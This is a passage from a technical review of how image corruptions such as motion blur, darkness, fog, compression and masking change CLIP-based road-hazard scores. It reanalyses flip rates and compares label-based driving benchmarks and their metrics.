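Richards's FNR and FPR columns give the share of all frames in which corruption changes the verdict from hazardous to safe and from safe to hazardous. The abbreviations normally stand for the false negative rate, which is the share of truly hazardous scenes that a detector misses, and the false positive rate, the share of safe scenes in which it raises an alarm. Richards has no hazard labels, so he compares the corrupted verdict with the clean verdict instead. The two figures in every row add up to the flip rate, apart from rounding,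 which shows that he divides by the number of all frames. If they were rates within the hazardous and safe groups, the flip rate would be their weighted average and lie between them, but 24.2 does not lie between 4.2 and 20.1.

The table gives changed verdicts as a share of all frames, so a corruption removes a larger share of the hazard verdicts than the table shows. If $p$ is the share of clean frames with a hazard verdict, motion blur removes $20.1\%/p$ of those verdicts. Richards does not report $p$, but it must be between 20.1% and 84.7%, because motion blur turned 20.1% of all frames from "hazard" to "no hazard" and occlusion turned 15.3% from "no hazard" to "hazard". The next table shows what three assumed values of $p$ would imply.

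| Corruption family | Hazard verdicts lost if p is 30% / 50% / 70% | "No hazard" verdicts that become alarms if p is 30% / 50% / 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 67% / 40% / 29% | 6% / 8% / 14% |
| Low light | 40% / 24% / 17% | 5% / 7% / 11% |
| JPEG compression | 34% / 20% / 15% | 1% / 1% / 2% |
| Fog | 17% / 10% / 7% | 8% / 12% / 19% |
| Occlusion | 8% / 5% / 4% | 22% / 31% / 51% |

Motion blur removes the hazard verdict from 20.1% of all frames, which would be two thirds of the hazard verdicts if $p$, the share of clean frames with a hazard verdict, were 30%. Fog removes and creates hazard verdicts in similar numbers of frames, but its rates depend on $p$. At $p=30\%$ it is twice as likely to remove an existing hazard verdict as to create one in a frame that had none, and at $p=70\%$ it is more than twice as likely to create one as to remove one. For JPEG compression and occlusion,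 which of the two is more likely doesn't depend on $p$. Motion blur would be more likely to create a hazard verdict than to remove one only if $p$ were above 83%.

### A common shift or scattered changes

The balance between the two directions also says something about how the scores move. Let $\delta=\Lambda(x')-\Lambda(x)$ be the signed change in the score. Suppose that the clean scores near zero are evenly spread, with density $f$, and that $\delta$ does not depend on the clean score. A frame with a positive clean score $s$ flips if $\delta<-s$. Adding this up over all $s$ gives

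$$\text{lost}=f\,\mathbb{E}[\max(-\delta,0)],\qquad \text{gained}=f\,\mathbb{E}[\max(\delta,0)],$$

where "lost" and "gained" are the shares of frames that lose or gain a hazard verdict. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{gained}-\text{lost}}{\text{gained}+\text{lost}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta]}{\mathbb{E}|\delta|}.$$

The ratio is −1 if the corruption lowers every score, +1 if it raises every score, and 0 if the rises and falls cancel. Using Richards's figures, the ratio is −0.87 for JPEG compression, −0.67 for Gaussian blur, −0.65 for motion blur, −0.56 for low light, −0.39 for downsampling, +0.06 for fog and +0.72 for occlusion. The density $f$ drops out of the ratio, so a modest change of threshold should alter the flip rates more than the balance between the directions. The assumptions are rough, since strong corruptions can move scores well beyond the region where the density is even.

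The ratio for JPEG compression fits the explanation that compression moves most frames in a similar direction relative to the phrases. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of 47 image encoders to predict how a picture had been processed. With encoders trained on images and text, such as CLIP, the classifiers could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used with more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet. A linear classifier can do that only if compression leaves a fairly consistent trace in the embedding. If that trace points partly along the difference between the leading phrases, which neither study measured, it will lower the hazard score regardless of what is on the road.

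### When the best-matching phrase changes

Richards also recorded how often the leading phrase in each set stayed the same after corruption.

| Corruption family | Same leading hazard phrase | Same leading non-hazard phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 30.6% | 38.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 39.4% | 55.6% |
| JPEG compression | 75.8% | 71.7% |
| Downsampling | 84.2% | 74.7% |
| Occlusion | 90.2% | 65.3% |
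| Low light | 93.6% | 71.0% |
| Fog | 94.6% | 73.4% |

A corruption can change a frame's leading hazard phrase without flipping its verdict. Motion blur changes the leading phrase in 69.4% of frames but flips the verdict in only 24.2%, so at least 45% of frames get a new leading phrase and keep their verdict. The reverse happens under low light, which changes the leading phrase in only 6.4% of frames but removes the hazard verdict in 12.0%, so at least 5.6% of frames lose the verdict but keep the same leading phrase.

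Across the seven families, flip rate correlates more strongly with the stability of the leading non-hazard phrase (rank correlation −0.95) than with that of the leading hazard phrase (−0.43), although seven points are few. The difference may arise because "a clear lane ahead" and "a clear road with no obstacles" mean almost the same thing, so a small movement of the embedding can swap them. Their stability may therefore just reflect how strongly a corruption disturbs the score.

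Richards does not report separately how the best hazard and best non-hazard similarities change, so any explanation is still conjecture. Blur may smear the outlines of the particular objects that the hazard phrases name, while the street still fits "a normal driving scene". The best hazard similarity would then fall further than the best non-hazard similarity. Low light may weaken all the hazard matches together, or strengthen the match with "an empty intersection". Either change would leave the top hazard phrase the same. For example, the frame might still match a cyclist better than a pedestrian.

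High stability may also mean very little. If "a stopped vehicle blocking traffic" ranks first on nearly every clean frame, it will probably rank first on nearly every dark one too. The top-ranked phrase also may not name the danger. CLIP can overlook a person when a bus or a motorcycle dominates the picture, according to *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026). *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that once a picture contains more than six to eight objects, its embedding is about as close to the objects' labels as the embedding of random noise is. A busy junction easily has that many objects, so the ranking of hazard phrases there may depend on tiny differences. A change in the top-ranked phrase under blur would then not mean that CLIP had recognised a cyclist in the clean frame and missed her in the blurred one.

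### Why masks remove so few hazard verdicts

Occlusion removes the hazard verdict in only 2.5% of frames, fewer than one might expect. Richards's five masks cover 5% to 60% of the picture, 32.5% on average. If each hazard verdict depended on one small object and the masks fell at random, they would hide that object about a third of the time. But the 2.5% of frames amounts to 5% of the hazard verdicts if $p$, the share of frames with a hazard verdict before masking, is 50%, and to at most 12.4% with the smallest possible $p$. This comparison assumes that his figure combines the five severities, which he does not state.

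Perhaps the score responds to the general look of a busy street, and enough of that remains after masking. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. They showed CLIP models pictures of two objects and asked which description fitted. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 chose the description with both objects in 62.9% of cases when the main object was near the centre, but in only 31.9% when it was off to the side or underneath. ViT-L/14 did so in 94.2% and 76.7% of cases. In one example, the concept "dog" vanished from the embedding when the dog moved to the edge of the picture. If a pedestrian at the kerb contributes that little to the embedding, covering her will barely change the score.

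Another explanation is that the mask hides real hazards but raises the score by itself. A large blank area may resemble an obstacle, or it may weaken the match with "a clear lane ahead". The leading hazard phrase stays the same in 90.2% of occluded frames, which is somewhat more consistent with a weaker non-hazard match than with a newly recognised obstacle. But if the leading phrase was already "a stopped vehicle blocking traffic", the mask may have strengthened the match with that phrase. Testing masks of the same size on open sky and on the road ahead would help to separate these explanations.

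### When "hazard" is the right answer

Richards describes the flips from "no hazard" to "hazard" as false positives. This label is questionable for fog and occlusion, because a driver who cannot see the road is in danger even if the road is empty. Greer and colleagues treated low visibility as a hazard in its own right, and their CLIP detectors found it more reliably than any other type.

Crashes on real roads support their choice. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect glare or airborne obscurants that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and requested more data from Tesla in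 a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The case does not concern CLIP, but it shows why failing to warn of a hazard in poor visibility can be the dangerous error.

If dense fog counts as a hazard, flips to "hazard" are corrections and flips to "no hazard" are errors. Frames that stay at "no hazard" are also errors, but the flip rate does not count them. With $p=50\%$, fog would leave 49.3% of frames at "no hazard". That may be acceptable for the thinnest fog in Richards's range, but for the densest it would be a serious failure, and a low flip rate would make the failure look like stability.

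Even a correct alarm may be raised for the wrong reason. None of Richards's six hazard phrases mentions visibility, so a foggy frame can be labeled a "hazard" only by matching something like road debris or a stopped vehicle better than the harmless phrases. A car can steer around debris, but in fog it should slow down or hand over control. Separate outputs for the state of the road and the clarity of the view would avoid this confusion. Aher takes a similar approach in DRIVE-C, labeling the driving clips with a sensor-health index that depends only on the type and strength of the corruption, regardless of traffic.

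### When the clean verdict was wrong

A flip is an error only if the clean verdict was right. Let $A$ be the share of correct verdicts on clean frames, and suppose that the corruption does not change what the right answer is. With only two possible verdicts, each flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. The accuracy after corruption is therefore

$$A'=A-F_{\text{right}}+F_{\text{wrong}},$$

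where $F_{\text{right}}$ is the share of all frames that had a right verdict and flipped, and $F_{\text{wrong}}$ the share that had a wrong one and flipped. The flip rate $F$ is the sum of the two, so it limits how far accuracy can move in either direction. Motion blur, with 24.2% flips, could cost up to 24.2 percentage points of accuracy or, in principle, add as many.

If right and wrong verdicts flip equally often, accuracy changes by $F(1-2A)$. For motion blur, it would fall by 14.5 points if 80% of the clean verdicts were correct and stay the same if 50% were. The actual loss is probably smaller than the formula gives, because wrong verdicts probably flip more often than right ones. Frames with scores near zero flip first, and those are presumably the frames that the score classifies worst.

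Image corruption can increase CLIP's measured accuracy. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) compared CLIP's safety answers with reference labels. The share of wrong answers fell from 58% on clean street images to 24% under moderate motion blur, but rose to 78% in the strongest darkness. They rightly interpret the improvement as instability. A model that answers "safe" to every blurred picture will score well if most of the scenes are safe, even though it will miss every pedestrian.

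Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn the distinction into two requirements. Prediction preservation requires the model to give the same answer before and after the image is changed, and correctness preservation requires that its accuracy not fall. Richards's flip rate measures prediction preservation. Both requirements cover only the range of changes that people can tolerate. To find that range, the researchers showed about 2,000 participants pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each contained a car. They scored how much each picture had been altered from 0 (invisible or an improvement) to 1, using a standard estimate of how much visual information survives, and looked for the point at which people's performance dropped significantly.

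People's answers can start to change before their accuracy noticeably drops. When the researchers altered the contrast, answers began to differ from those for the original pictures at a visual change of 0.28, but accuracy held up until 0.77. For defocus blur the two limits were 0.94 and 0.98, so people can still recognise a car in a badly blurred photograph.

The same procedure would suit hazard scores. People would judge clean and corrupted road frames, and the model would have to stay correct at every level of corruption where people do. Where people also fail, the model should probably output a warning about visibility. The study would need its own participants because the limits depend on the images. Hu and colleagues found a limit of 0.94 for JPEG compression on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images.

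### How the severity ranges affect the ranking

Richards spaced his five severities evenly within each family, but the same level isn't necessarily equally strong across families. Level 3 is a motion-blur kernel of 14 pixels, a fog density of 0.45 or a mask over 32.5% of the frame, and these are not equal in any obvious sense. Other driving studies chose different ranges and sometimes a different operation under the same name. For example, *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a dirty lens with patches of strong blur.

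| Study | Motion blur kernel | Occlusion | Fog | Darkness or glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards | 3 to 25 pixels | mask over 5% to 60% | density 0.15 to 0.75 | brightness scale 0.8 to 0.2 |
| Cheng and Li | 7, 15 and 25 pixels | rectangle over 8%, 15% and 25% | none | darkening with added noise |
| Mammen and colleagues | 15 to 34 pixels | two to four blurred ellipses | opacity 0.4 to 0.8 | bright glare spot |

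Three of Richards's five masks cover more of the frame than Cheng and Li's largest. If he had stopped at 25%, occlusion would probably have caused fewer flips and might have ranked below Gaussian blur and low light. If he had used a motion-blur range like that of Mammen and colleagues, he would have left out the nearly invisible 3-pixel kernel, and motion blur's lead would probably have grown.

Downsampling may rank last because of this problem. CLIP shrinks every frame anyway, so perhaps only the strongest level of downsampling has much effect. If the 5.9% is an average over the five levels and nearly all the flips occur at the strongest one, the rate there would be close to 30%, which is above the average for motion blur. Flip rates for each level would show whether this is the case.

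Several benchmarks try to put corruptions on a common scale. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. If a corruption has a direct counterpart in an older benchmark, the paper matches the counterpart's average SSIM at every level. It keeps the other corruptions only within a similar SSIM range. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth, aims for an SSIM of 0.7 for blur, weather, colour and quality changes, but 0.2 for noise, because noise lowers SSIM far more than it bothers a viewer. In a small user study with 140 comparisons, participants picked the intended strength as a "reasonable" corruption 87% of the time.

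Comparing corruptions at equal visual strength would rank their effects on CLIP more fairly. Their risk on the road also depends on how often each condition occurs and how severe it usually is. A mask over 60% of the frame might flip many verdicts but still pose less risk than slight motion blur on every night drive.

Richards's seven families also leave out sensor noise, rain and snow. Aher includes all three in DRIVE-C, along with glare and overexposure. Noise is the most important omission because it reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C more than blur or fog did. Real cameras also produce more noise in the dark, so the 15.4% for low light applies to dark images with unusually little noise. It is unknown whether noise mainly hides hazards or mainly raises false alarms. Rain and snow could do both at once, since drops on the lens cover parts of the scene much as a mask does, while streaks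 and flakes blur the rest.

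## Tests against labelled driving images

Unlike a flip rate, a test against labels shows whether a changed answer became better or worse, and it also counts the wrong answers that corruption leaves unchanged. With more than two possible answers, a change can also replace one wrong answer with another.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) separates harmful from helpful changes in the answers that generative models give to questions about ordinary pictures. On the MMBench question set, mild corruption turned 1.79% of answers from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, so more than a third of these changes were improvements. Under strong corruption, the figures were 6.33% and 1.78%. Because a flip rate counts both kinds of change, it overstates the loss of accuracy by a larger proportion when the corruption is mild.

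### Four measures of damage

DeepBench, the benchmark that Koddenbrock and colleagues built for contrastive models, uses four measures. Three need labels. The first is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the separate classes:

$$\mathrm{BA}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_k}{n_k},$$

where class $k$ has $n_k$ images and the model gets $r_k$ of them right. If there are four classes, a model that answers "car" every time scores 25%, however many of the images show cars.

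The second and third measures compare a model $f$ with a baseline model $b$. Let $E(f)$ be the error rate of $f$ on clean images and $E(f,c)$ its error rate under corruption $c$, averaged over the strengths. For a set $C$ of corruptions, mean corruption error and relative corruption error are

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{E(f,c)}{E(b,c)},\qquad \mathrm{rCE}=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{E(f,c)-E(f)}{E(b,c)-E(b)}.$$

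Mean corruption error compares how often a model and a baseline model are wrong on corrupted images. Relative corruption error compares only the errors that corruption adds. Lower scores are better on both measures, which come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who used AlexNet as the baseline. DeepBench instead uses CLIP's ViT-L/14, which therefore scores 1 on both by definition.

The fourth measure, label flip probability, does without labels. It is the probability that a corruption with randomly drawn settings $\theta$ changes the model's answer:

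$$\mathrm{FP}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[f(c(x,\theta))\neq f(x)\big].$$

Koddenbrock and colleagues average it over all images and divide by the baseline's value, which gives a relative flip rate.

### Naming one object at a time

The driving part of DeepBench uses KITTI, a collection of traffic recordings with a box around each object. Koddenbrock and colleagues cut out objects whose boxes do not overlap and sorted the crops into cars, people, trams and trucks. The largest class has 4,660 crops and the smallest 156, so balanced accuracy is the right choice.

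They used a language model, GPT-4o, to choose the corruptions. They gave it a description of the domain and a list of candidates, and kept the corruptions it chose in most of ten runs. For driving, the set includes changes in brightness and contrast, Gaussian noise, motion blur, rain and shadows. The candidates did not include fog, JPEG compression or a mask over part of the picture, so the results do not cover three of Richards's seven families.

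| Model | Clean balanced accuracy | Corruption error | Relative corruption error | Relative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (baseline) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SigLIP | 0.80 | 1.09 | 5.94 | 0.88 |
| ALIGN | 0.86 | 1.05 | 10.39 | 0.91 |

ALIGN looks ten times as fragile as CLIP by relative corruption error, and almost as good as CLIP by corruption error. The two figures fit together if CLIP's error rate rises by only about 1.5 points, from 26% to 27.5%. ALIGN's error rate would then rise by 15 points, from 14% to 29%. Dividing 29 by 27.5 gives 1.05, and dividing 15 by 1.5 gives 10. SigLIP's error rate would rise by about 10 points, from 20% to 30%. (The calculation treats the published averages of ratios as ratios of averages, so it is approximate.)

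All three models get between 70% and 73% of corrupted crops right. Corruption eliminates ALIGN's 12-point lead but leaves it barely behind CLIP. The tenfold difference in relative error comes mostly from dividing by CLIP's small rise in error rate, 1.5 points. If CLIP's error rate had risen by 0.75 points, ALIGN's relative error would have been 20 with no change in ALIGN's own results. The 1.5-point rise is also a weak basis for a ratio, because nine changed answers in the class of 156 crops would be enough to produce it.

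CLIP changes its answers more often than the other two models, yet it loses the least accuracy. Presumably many of its changes correct a mistake or replace it with another one. The comparison is not exact, because the flip rate weights each crop equally and balanced accuracy weights each class equally. Koddenbrock and colleagues also report the correlation between flip probability and balanced accuracy across the corruptions, which is −0.99 for ALIGN and −0.96 for SigLIP, but −0.79 for CLIP. On food photographs it is −1.00 for CLIP as well. How well flip probability can replace labels therefore depends on the images, and the driving crops are among the worst cases for CLIP. This is a reason for caution with label-free flip rates on road scenes, including Richards's.

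The same measures disagree about the versions of CLIP.

| CLIP version | Clean balanced accuracy | Corruption error | Relative corruption error | Relative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 1.25 | 2.37 | 1.16 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.66 | 1.27 | 3.74 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6.59 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 2.38 | 0.75 |
| ViT-L/14 (baseline) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
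| ViT-L/14 with QuickGELU | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

ViT-B/32 has the highest clean accuracy, the lowest corruption error and (with ViT-B/16) the lowest flip rate, but by far the worst relative corruption error. Its clean accuracy is higher than the baseline's and drops more under corruption, yet it still makes the fewest mistakes on corrupted crops. Corruption error is more useful for a car that has to recognise a person in the rain, while relative corruption error is better for judging how well a model keeps its clean accuracy when images are corrupted.

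Corruption errors from the comparison with ALIGN and the comparison of CLIP versions do not share a baseline. CLIP's ViT-L/14 scores 0.74 in the first and 0.69 in the second. In five of the six domains, its clean accuracy in the first comparison equals that of the QuickGELU version in the second. QuickGELU is an activation function, a simple formula applied to the network's intermediate values. OpenAI's CLIP code uses it, so the 0.69 may come from running the same weights with a function that does not suit them.

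This also affects what we can conclude about input resolution, on which Koddenbrock and colleagues contradict themselves. They write that higher resolution lowers robustness in every domain, and shortly afterwards that the 336-pixel model is more robust than the baseline in every domain. Their corruption errors support the second statement. But compared with the QuickGELU version, the 336-pixel model has lower errors only in driving (0.85 against 0.87) and people recognition, and higher errors in the other four domains. I would not conclude from these numbers that higher resolution helps, and a crop filled by one object is a poor test of that anyway.

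Cropping also makes the task easier, which probably hides damage from corruption. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) used COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, to test detectors that find objects from text descriptions. When they pixelated the pictures by shrinking and enlarging them, the detectors kept more accuracy on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on those of 32 by 32 or less. The detectors were very robust when a picture contained one object and got worse once it contained more than three. A KITTI crop has one object that fills the frame, whereas a street scene has many objects, most of them small.

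### Listing the objects in a street

Cheng and Li used whole scenes from Cityscapes, a set of urban street images in which every pixel has a class label. They applied motion blur, low light and occlusion at three severities each, and compared the models' answers with the labels in three ways. For image $i$, let $V_i$ be the set of objects the model names, $G_i$ the set of objects in the labels, $C_i$ the safety-critical ones among them, $m_i$ the model's answer on whether it is safe to proceed, and $a_i$ the reference answer. Over $N$ images, the rates of invented objects, critical omissions and wrong safety answers are

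$$\frac1N\sum_i\frac{|V_i\setminus G_i|}{|V_i|},\qquad \frac1N\sum_i\big[C_i\not\subseteq V_i\big],\qquad \frac1N\sum_i\big[m_i\neq a_i\big],$$

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

| Condition | Invented, CLIP | Invented, SigLIP | Omission, CLIP | Omission, SigLIP | Wrong on safety, CLIP | Wrong on safety, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
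| Low light 1 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Low light 2 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Low light 3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Motion blur 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Motion blur 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Motion blur 3 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Occlusion 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
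| Occlusion 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Occlusion 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

CLIP leaves out at least one critical object in 94% of clean images, so corruption can raise this rate by at most six percentage points. The measure is strict because missing one object counts the same as missing several. If a street contains four critical classes and a model names each of them half of the time, independently, it will miss at least one in $1-0.5^4\approx94\%$ of images. A model that named none of the four would score 100%.

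The method may also force omissions. CLIP cannot write a list, so Cheng and Li take the $K$ objects with the highest similarity to the image, but they do not give the value of $K$. If $K$ were 3, every scene with a pedestrian, a cyclist, a traffic light and a traffic sign would count as an omission, even with a perfect ranking. Asking about each object separately, with its own threshold, would show which objects CLIP misses. Cheng and Li describe such yes-or-no questions but do not report the results by class.

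The paper's table does not support its conclusion that corruption substantially increases CLIP's errors. Nine corrupted conditions and three measures give 27 comparisons with the clean images for each model. CLIP does worse in 11, better in 12 and the same in four. SigLIP does worse in 12, better in 13 and the same in two. The rate of invented objects rises for both models under motion blur, and somewhat in low light, but it falls under every mask.

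Occlusion even reduces omissions, although the labels come from the uncovered image, so a hidden pedestrian still counts as present. The model presumably lists a fixed number of objects, so the mask must change which ones it lists. Perhaps a plain rectangle makes "traffic sign" rank higher. Since most city streets contain a traffic sign, omissions would then fall without the model having recognised more of the scene.

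Cheng and Li's other main conclusion is that moderate losses in segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, go with severe failures in the vision-language models. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the label overlap by the total area they cover, and then averages the results over the classes. But not all the losses are moderate. The mIoU of DeepLabV3+, a conventional segmentation network, falls from 0.77 on clean images to 0.43 under the strongest blur and 0.26 in the strongest darkness.

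They also report that models omit more objects when segmentation is worse, with a moderate negative correlation between segmentation quality and omissions. But the correlation between DeepLabV3+'s ten scores and the omission rates in the tables is +0.06 for CLIP and +0.67 for SigLIP, the opposite of what they describe. Their claim that segmentation quality hardly predicts the safety answers is better supported, with correlations of −0.12 and +0.12.

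### Is it safe to proceed?

CLIP gave more wrong safety answers in the strongest darkness and fewer under moderate blur, but how far to trust these changes depends on the number of images, which Cheng and Li do not give. Of the 70 omission, safety and answer-format rates in their three tables, 69 are multiples of 0.02. A sample of 50 images would produce this pattern, but a large sample would be very unlikely to.

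With 50 images, the rise in darkness is ten more wrong answers, and the fall under blur is 17 fewer. The fall is statistically significant at the 5% level regardless of which individual answers changed. The rise is significant only if few answers also changed from wrong to right. A difference as small as the one between 0.58 and 0.52, which is three images, is not significant.

The reference answers are a bigger problem, because Cityscapes labels roads, people and cars but not whether it is safe to keep driving, and Cheng and Li do not explain who or what decided this. SigLIP's error rate is 0.88 or 0.89 in four of the six blur and occlusion conditions and never exceeds 0.89. A model would produce this pattern if it gave the same answer for nearly every picture and the reference answer was the opposite for 88% of them.

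On this reading, CLIP's figures would mostly reflect which of the two answers it favours. Darkness moves it towards the answer that is rare in the reference, and blur and masks move it towards the common one. Neither shift would mean that CLIP understood the scene better or worse.

Cheng and Li's results also differ from Richards's in which corruptions act in the same direction. In Richards's study, motion blur and low light both removed hazard verdicts, while occlusion added them. In Cheng and Li's study, blur and occlusion shifted CLIP's error rate in one direction and low light shifted it in the other. The studies used different phrases, images and possibly encoders, and Cheng and Li's low-light condition included noise. These results don't justify assuming that a corruption always moves a safety score in the same direction.

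Cheng and Li also tested Qwen2-VL, a generative model, which was marked wrong on safety in 98% to 100% of cases, mostly because the software counted any reply it could not read as yes or no as wrong. Only 2% to 22% of replies contained a readable decision. If there were 50 images per condition, the ten conditions produced 60 readable decisions, of which three agreed with the reference, compared with about 30 expected from random guessing. The reference or the software that reads the replies is at least as suspect as the model when a capable model disagrees with the reference this consistently.

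The scoring also counts an answer that may be right as a failure. Cheng and Li show a proprietary GPT model a junction where people are crossing, and the model replies "uncertain" when a large mask blocks the middle of the view. Their rules treat this reply as a failure, although a driver who could not see the road ahead should also be uncertain.

### Real night, fog, rain and snow

DeepBench and Cheng and Li both add corruptions to images by computer. Other tests use photographs taken in bad conditions, though mostly with models that researchers trained further on labelled images. Night is consistently the hardest condition in these tests.

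In *ClearVision*, Sivaraman, Adu-Gyamfi and colleagues (2025) sorted pictures from roadside cameras in Ames, Iowa, into rain, snow and no precipitation. Their fine-tuned EVA-02, an image encoder that they combined with CLIP, classified 97.21% of daytime pictures correctly but only 63.40% of nighttime pictures. SigLIP 2 reached 67.00% at night, compared with about a third for guessing.

The overall accuracy of EVA-02 was 96.55%, close to the daytime figure. If the overall, daytime and night-time figures come from the same test set, only about 2% of its pictures were taken at night, so the overall accuracy can be high even though the model fails on more than a third of the night-time pictures. The size of the test set is unclear. Sivaraman and colleagues put it at 4,564 pictures, but the share they set aside from their 11,178 pictures would be about 470. The cameras are also fixed above the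 road, and the model's task was to name the weather, which is different from noticing a pedestrian.

The main source for views from the car is *ACDC* (2021), a set of labelled driving images from Switzerland. Each recording has only one difficulty: fog, night, rain or snow. *Vireo* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares segmentation models on its 406 validation images. Four of the models build on CLIP and were trained on the pixel labels of Cityscapes, which has no such conditions. The table gives their mIoU in per cent on ACDC and, for comparison, on Mapillary, a varied collection of street images.

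| CLIP-based model | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-CLIP | 40.8 | 64.4 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| SED | 38.7 | 69.0 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| CAT-Seg | 37.2 | 58.3 | 45.6 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| EBSeg | 27.7 | 56.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 63.4 |

Two of the four models do better in fog than on Mapillary, but all four do worse at night, by 17 to 36 points. The windscreen cannot explain the drop at night, because the camera was mounted outside it for ACDC's night images and behind it for those in fog, rain and snow.

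We can infer little from these results about the zero-shot similarity that a hazard score uses, because the models were trained to segment street scenes. Without such training, CLIP segments them very poorly even in clear weather. *Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2025) compared CLIP's patch vectors with the names of the Cityscapes classes and got an mIoU of 6.5%, which leaves little room for a corruption to lower the score further.

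Night is the worst of the four conditions for all twelve models in Chen and colleagues' comparison, including those that do not use CLIP. The best of the earlier models reaches 57.4% at night, well above the four CLIP-based ones, so the choice of encoder and training method matters a great deal. Training on bad conditions does not remove the gap either. *LiDSeg* (2026) describes a model that was trained on ACDC's own images and still does worst at night, with an mIoU of 55% to 56%. The paper's explanation is that fog, rain and snow change the three colour channels in much the same way, which a network can learn to correct, while darkness changes each channel differently.

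Bad weather and darkness affect conventional detectors more for some objects than for others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested several of these detectors on ACDC, with clear images from BDD100K as the reference. Pedestrian scores were between 0.46 and 0.58 in fog and snow, but between 0.31 and 0.42 in rain and at night. Truck scores were at least 0.54 in fog and fell as low as 0.06 at night. Cars remained comparatively easy to detect in most conditions.

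Richards's simulated low light also flipped more verdicts than his simulated fog, so the order is the same. But it ranked only fourth of the seven corruptions, and it is probably milder than a real night.

### Why weather scores are hard to compare

Real images of foggy and clear roads differ in more than the weather, a problem that simulation avoids. ACDC includes views of the same places in good conditions, but *WeatherProof* (2023) points out that they do not match closely enough to serve as pairs. A model may therefore score well in fog because fog does little harm, or because the foggy roads were emptier.

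Results from a single set of driving images can be misleading about which weather is hardest for a model. Pathak and colleagues tested GLIP, a detector that matches phrases to parts of an image but is not a CLIP model, on two sets of driving images without training it on either. On BDD100K, GLIP scored higher in fog (46.6) than in snow (43.7), under partly cloudy skies (43.4) or in rain (41.7). On DAWN, a set of images taken in bad weather, its score in fog was the lowest for any condition, at 32.6 compared with 40.5 in rain.

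They also looked at GLIP's internal representations of the BDD100K images. Overcast images formed a cluster well separated from the clear-weather images, while rain and snow images mostly overlapped with the clear-weather ones. Yet overcast images had the highest detection score, 47.4, and rain images the lowest. As with embedding drift and the hazard score, the largest shift in representation did not coincide with the worst performance.

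Definitions of the conditions vary. BDD100K labels a scene snowy if there is snow on the ground, *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025) uses the word only for falling snow, and ACDC includes both. Snow on the ground changes the look of the road, whereas falling snow hides objects on it, so a score for "snow" may measure the effect of either.

Some weather also removes information from the image entirely. *WeatherProof* (2024), which uses CLIP to guide a segmentation model, reports failures where fog covers the background completely, and warns that large snowflakes close to the lens can do the same in single frames. The labels still include the hidden objects, so the model is marked wrong for missing things that nobody could see in the image. This scoring is arguably right for a hazard detector, provided that a warning about poor visibility counts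 as a correct answer.

### Small signs and noisy pictures

Distance degrades an object's image much as downsampling does, and fine-tuned CLIP still performs well. For *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million pictures of traffic signs in 454 classes. After fine-tuning, CLIP's ViT-B/16 recognised 95.3% of the test signs and 93.1% of those smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the highest accuracy on small signs among the 19 models. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 92.6% of all the test signs and 87.7% of the small ones.

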